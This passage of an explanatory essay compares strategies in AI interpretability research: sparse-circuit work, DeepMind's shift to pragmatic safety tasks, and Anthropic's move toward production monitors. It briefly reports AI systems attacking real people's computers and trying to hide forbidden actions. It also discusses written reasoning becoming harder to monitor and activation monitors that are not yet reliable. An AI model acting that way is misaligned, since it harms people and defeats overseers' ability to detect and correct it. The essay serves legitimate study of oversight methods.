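2. Choose a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark.
3. Remove as much of the network as possible while it still does the task well. Replace each removed part's activation with its average over the training data.

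The researchers did this for 20 tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they removed only a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron's value is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark. The 2022 circuit for choosing between two names needed 26 whole attention heads and did not explain any neurons.

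A second circuit decides whether a Python list should close with one bracket or two. It averages a bracket signal over the text, roughly

depth signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens so far

and predicts two closing brackets if the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the circuit correctly closes both. If the same list runs to 40 tokens, the signal falls to 0.05 and the circuit closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this error. The complete model did make it, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

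This short explanation led the researchers to an edge case they had not known about. It is a small success, though. They worked out only three circuits by hand, chose ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Sparsity severely limits capability. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights constant produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models can have smaller circuits and predict better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. This might let researchers study an existing model through its sparse counterpart,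 but the results are preliminary.

Gao admitted that randomly chosen neurons and connections were much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This makes it less likely that the published circuits were interpretable only by chance.

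In the longer term, Gao plans to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and use the lessons from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. DeepMind's researchers see no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the best models, and think that results from tiny models too often turn out to be quirks of those models. If neurons in ordinary models are as clean as Cammarata believes, researchers may be able to skip the special training, which would help Gao's cause more than a larger sparse model would.

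### Would Newton have passed the test?

The first commenter on DeepMind's post objected to asking researchers how their work will be useful, arguing that this is nearly impossible to say in advance for the most important discoveries. The commenter gave the example of Newton, who could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, let alone before he invented it, and who would have done worse if he had considered only plans that might produce something useful within ten years.

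Newton is an extreme case, and the argument leaves out the many curious people who discovered nothing useful. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, deliberate improvements. But interpretability has its own modest examples, such as the discovery of induction heads, which Potts credits with improving later models.

The DeepMind post itself describes a stronger example, a project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic that began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal, then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant character. They arrived at a measurable question only after finding this direction: would the model be harder to jailbreak if it were held at a high value along it? Two weeks and one short extension might not have been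 enough to get that far. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a proxy task, but say that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so most researchers should not copy its approach.

They also agree that some researchers should do undirected work, but they argue that too many already do, because people in the field enjoy it. They think persisting with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great, and that a deadline at least forces people to ask whether their idea is a great one.

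It is reasonable to worry that practical metrics will crowd out understanding, but researchers who seek full understanding use metrics too, such as the SAE reconstruction scores from which DeepMind's team learned little. Gao also wants the field to compete on metrics, though stricter ones, and says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. DeepMind's researchers would judge an ambitious method by whether it helps with a task, and Gao by whether its explanation is correct, so a method could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

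### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Full understanding had proved difficult, and over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

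Lindsey's reasons differ from the critics'. One is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less dependable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have misbehaved, for example by attacking real people's computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

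DeepMind advises researchers to try the simplest method first, which in the Gemini investigation was reading the model's reasoning. This advice becomes more complicated if models write down less of what they compute, because reading their reasoning will fail more often and researchers who follow the advice will look at activations sooner.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' approach of translating activations into words has proved more tractable than a complete explanation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is close to what Nanda predicted in 2025 and well short of the scan that Amodei hoped to have by 2027.

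The update partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott. The company most committed to full explanation has stopped making it the main goal, as they urged, but partly because it thinks the need to look inside models is growing. The monitors also make the claim of "roughly nonexistent" returns harder to defend, though a company can run a monitor that catches nothing a cheaper one would miss. But the critics could fairly argue that translated activations belong to the top-down approach.

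### Who would fund what?

| | Would support | Would cut back | View of the time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Top-down methods | Mechanistic interpretability as a whole | More time would help little, because complex systems resist this kind of explanation |
| Nanda and colleagues | Work tested on safety tasks in current models | Full reverse-engineering as the usual goal | Work should pay off within 10 years, and ideally within 2 to 5 |
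| Lindsey | Monitoring, investigations and some basic research | Full decomposition as the main goal | 6 to 18 months for most work |
| Gao | Simpler circuits and stricter tests | Nothing in particular | Sets no deadline |
| Amodei, in 2025 | More interpretability of every kind | Nothing within the field | The scan needs 5 to 10 years, but powerful AI might take only 1 or 2 |

Hendrycks and Hiscott's case is unusual because it hardly depends on how soon dangerous AI systems arrive. If networks cannot be explained from their parts, slower AI development would not make mechanistic interpretability succeed. The others could all change their minds if they learned that dangerous systems were either one year or 30 years away.

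The case for seeking a complete explanation depends on how much time researchers have and how quickly they can work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a complete explanation would take ten years and has a 10% chance of success, and that there is a 30% chance of having ten years. The chance of succeeding in time is then 3%. If a partial tool has a 50% chance of working next year, the complete explanation must be about 17 times as valuable to justify choosing it. Now suppose AI agents could do the ten years of work in two, and there is an 80% chance of having two years. The chance of succeeding in time rises to 8%, and the complete explanation needs to be only about six times as valuable. Someone who expects AI to speed up interpretability can therefore favour ambitious work even with little time left.

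The critics and DeepMind agree more about what to do next than they seem to. Nanda and colleagues recommend trying prompts, probes and steering before anything more elaborate, and probes and steering are standard top-down methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott would move money away from interpretability researchers, while DeepMind would give many of the same researchers different problems. Neither side wants to end the ambitious work entirely, so they disagree mainly about how much of the field should be devoted to it.

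Developers can also change the time available. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei called the delay substantial for an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is long enough for three of DeepMind's two-week trials, but it is only about 2% of the five years that Amodei thought was the minimum for developing a reliable scan.
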